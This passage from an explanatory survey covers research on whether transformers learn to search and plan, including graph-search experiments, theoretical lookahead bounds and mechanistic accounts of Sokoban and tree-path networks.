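A shallower network could do the same work by writing out its steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses one-layer transformers that write the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it.

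### Whether learned search scales to larger graphs

A tree has only one path between any two points, but in a general graph, paths can also merge. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) tested whether transformers can still learn to find a path in such graphs. The models received a graph, a start and a goal, and had to output the next point on a path from the start to the goal.

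Success depended heavily on the training examples. Randomly generated graphs rarely require looking many steps ahead, and a model trained on them did poorly on graphs that do. The researchers then built a balanced set, with every search distance equally common and no useful shortcuts. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 points.

This model could search further per layer than a model that traces back one connection at a time. For each point in the graph, it stored the set of points reachable from there, and each layer merged these sets, so the distance covered can double with each layer. In practice, the model often merged smaller sets than it could have.

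As the graphs grew, the share of eight-layer models that learned the task fell almost to zero, with 14 random starting points tried for each graph size. Making the models larger did not clearly help. Letting them write out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but they still struggled on larger graphs.

Later studies also found limits. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), small transformers learned to plan three steps ahead in their hidden states for most numbers of branches, but they soon lost nearly all of this ability as the number of steps or branches grew. The successful models seemed to work backwards from the goal. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that scale helped on grid-shaped graphs but not on graphs made of disconnected chains. The models in that study had to learn the connections from separate training examples, so the task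 also tested memory.

The design of the transformer does not seem to be the main obstacle. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, can carry out a written search while looking ahead internally by

1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps

That gives 9 steps for 6 layers and 513 for 12. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will produce them. Ma and Sojoudi also prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search (following one branch until it fails, then backing up) and apply it to new graphs. But that proof requires carefully chosen training data, and the model writes out every step of the search. The proof doesn't show that training can produce the long internal lookahead of the deeper networks.

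Saparov and colleagues conclude that larger transformers will not learn robust search through standard training, though they say much larger ones might. Their models were tiny, with hidden states of 16 numbers in the main experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since done well on new planning problems by reasoning in writing, so small models' trouble with written search does not reliably predict what large models can do. It is still unclear how far large models can search without writing anything down.

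### How far the explanations reach

The account of the tree transformer is nearly complete for paths of up to five connections. The Sokoban account covers more complicated behaviour but has larger gaps. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels or explain when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changed the plan for no apparent reason. But they found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

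Both explanations are more complete than those for Leela, where researchers have found important squares and attention heads but no full algorithm. They are also more general than the explanation of the carrot couplet, which is an attribution graph for a single prompt. The weights that extend a route in Sokoban, for example, do so on every board. Nobody has identified weights in a language model that carry out planning for poems in general.

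The Sokoban results show that a network can search without a built-in search program or a model of its environment, and the tree results show that next-token training can teach a network to work backwards from a later token.

Neither result makes it likely that a given language model plans its sentences. Training on Sokoban and search trees, like training on chess, rewarded foresight far more often than training on ordinary text does. The input also contained the goals, whereas a language model has to choose its own ending.

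The failures on large graphs don't carry over easily to language models either, since preparing for a rhyme is a much smaller problem than finding a path among 40 points.
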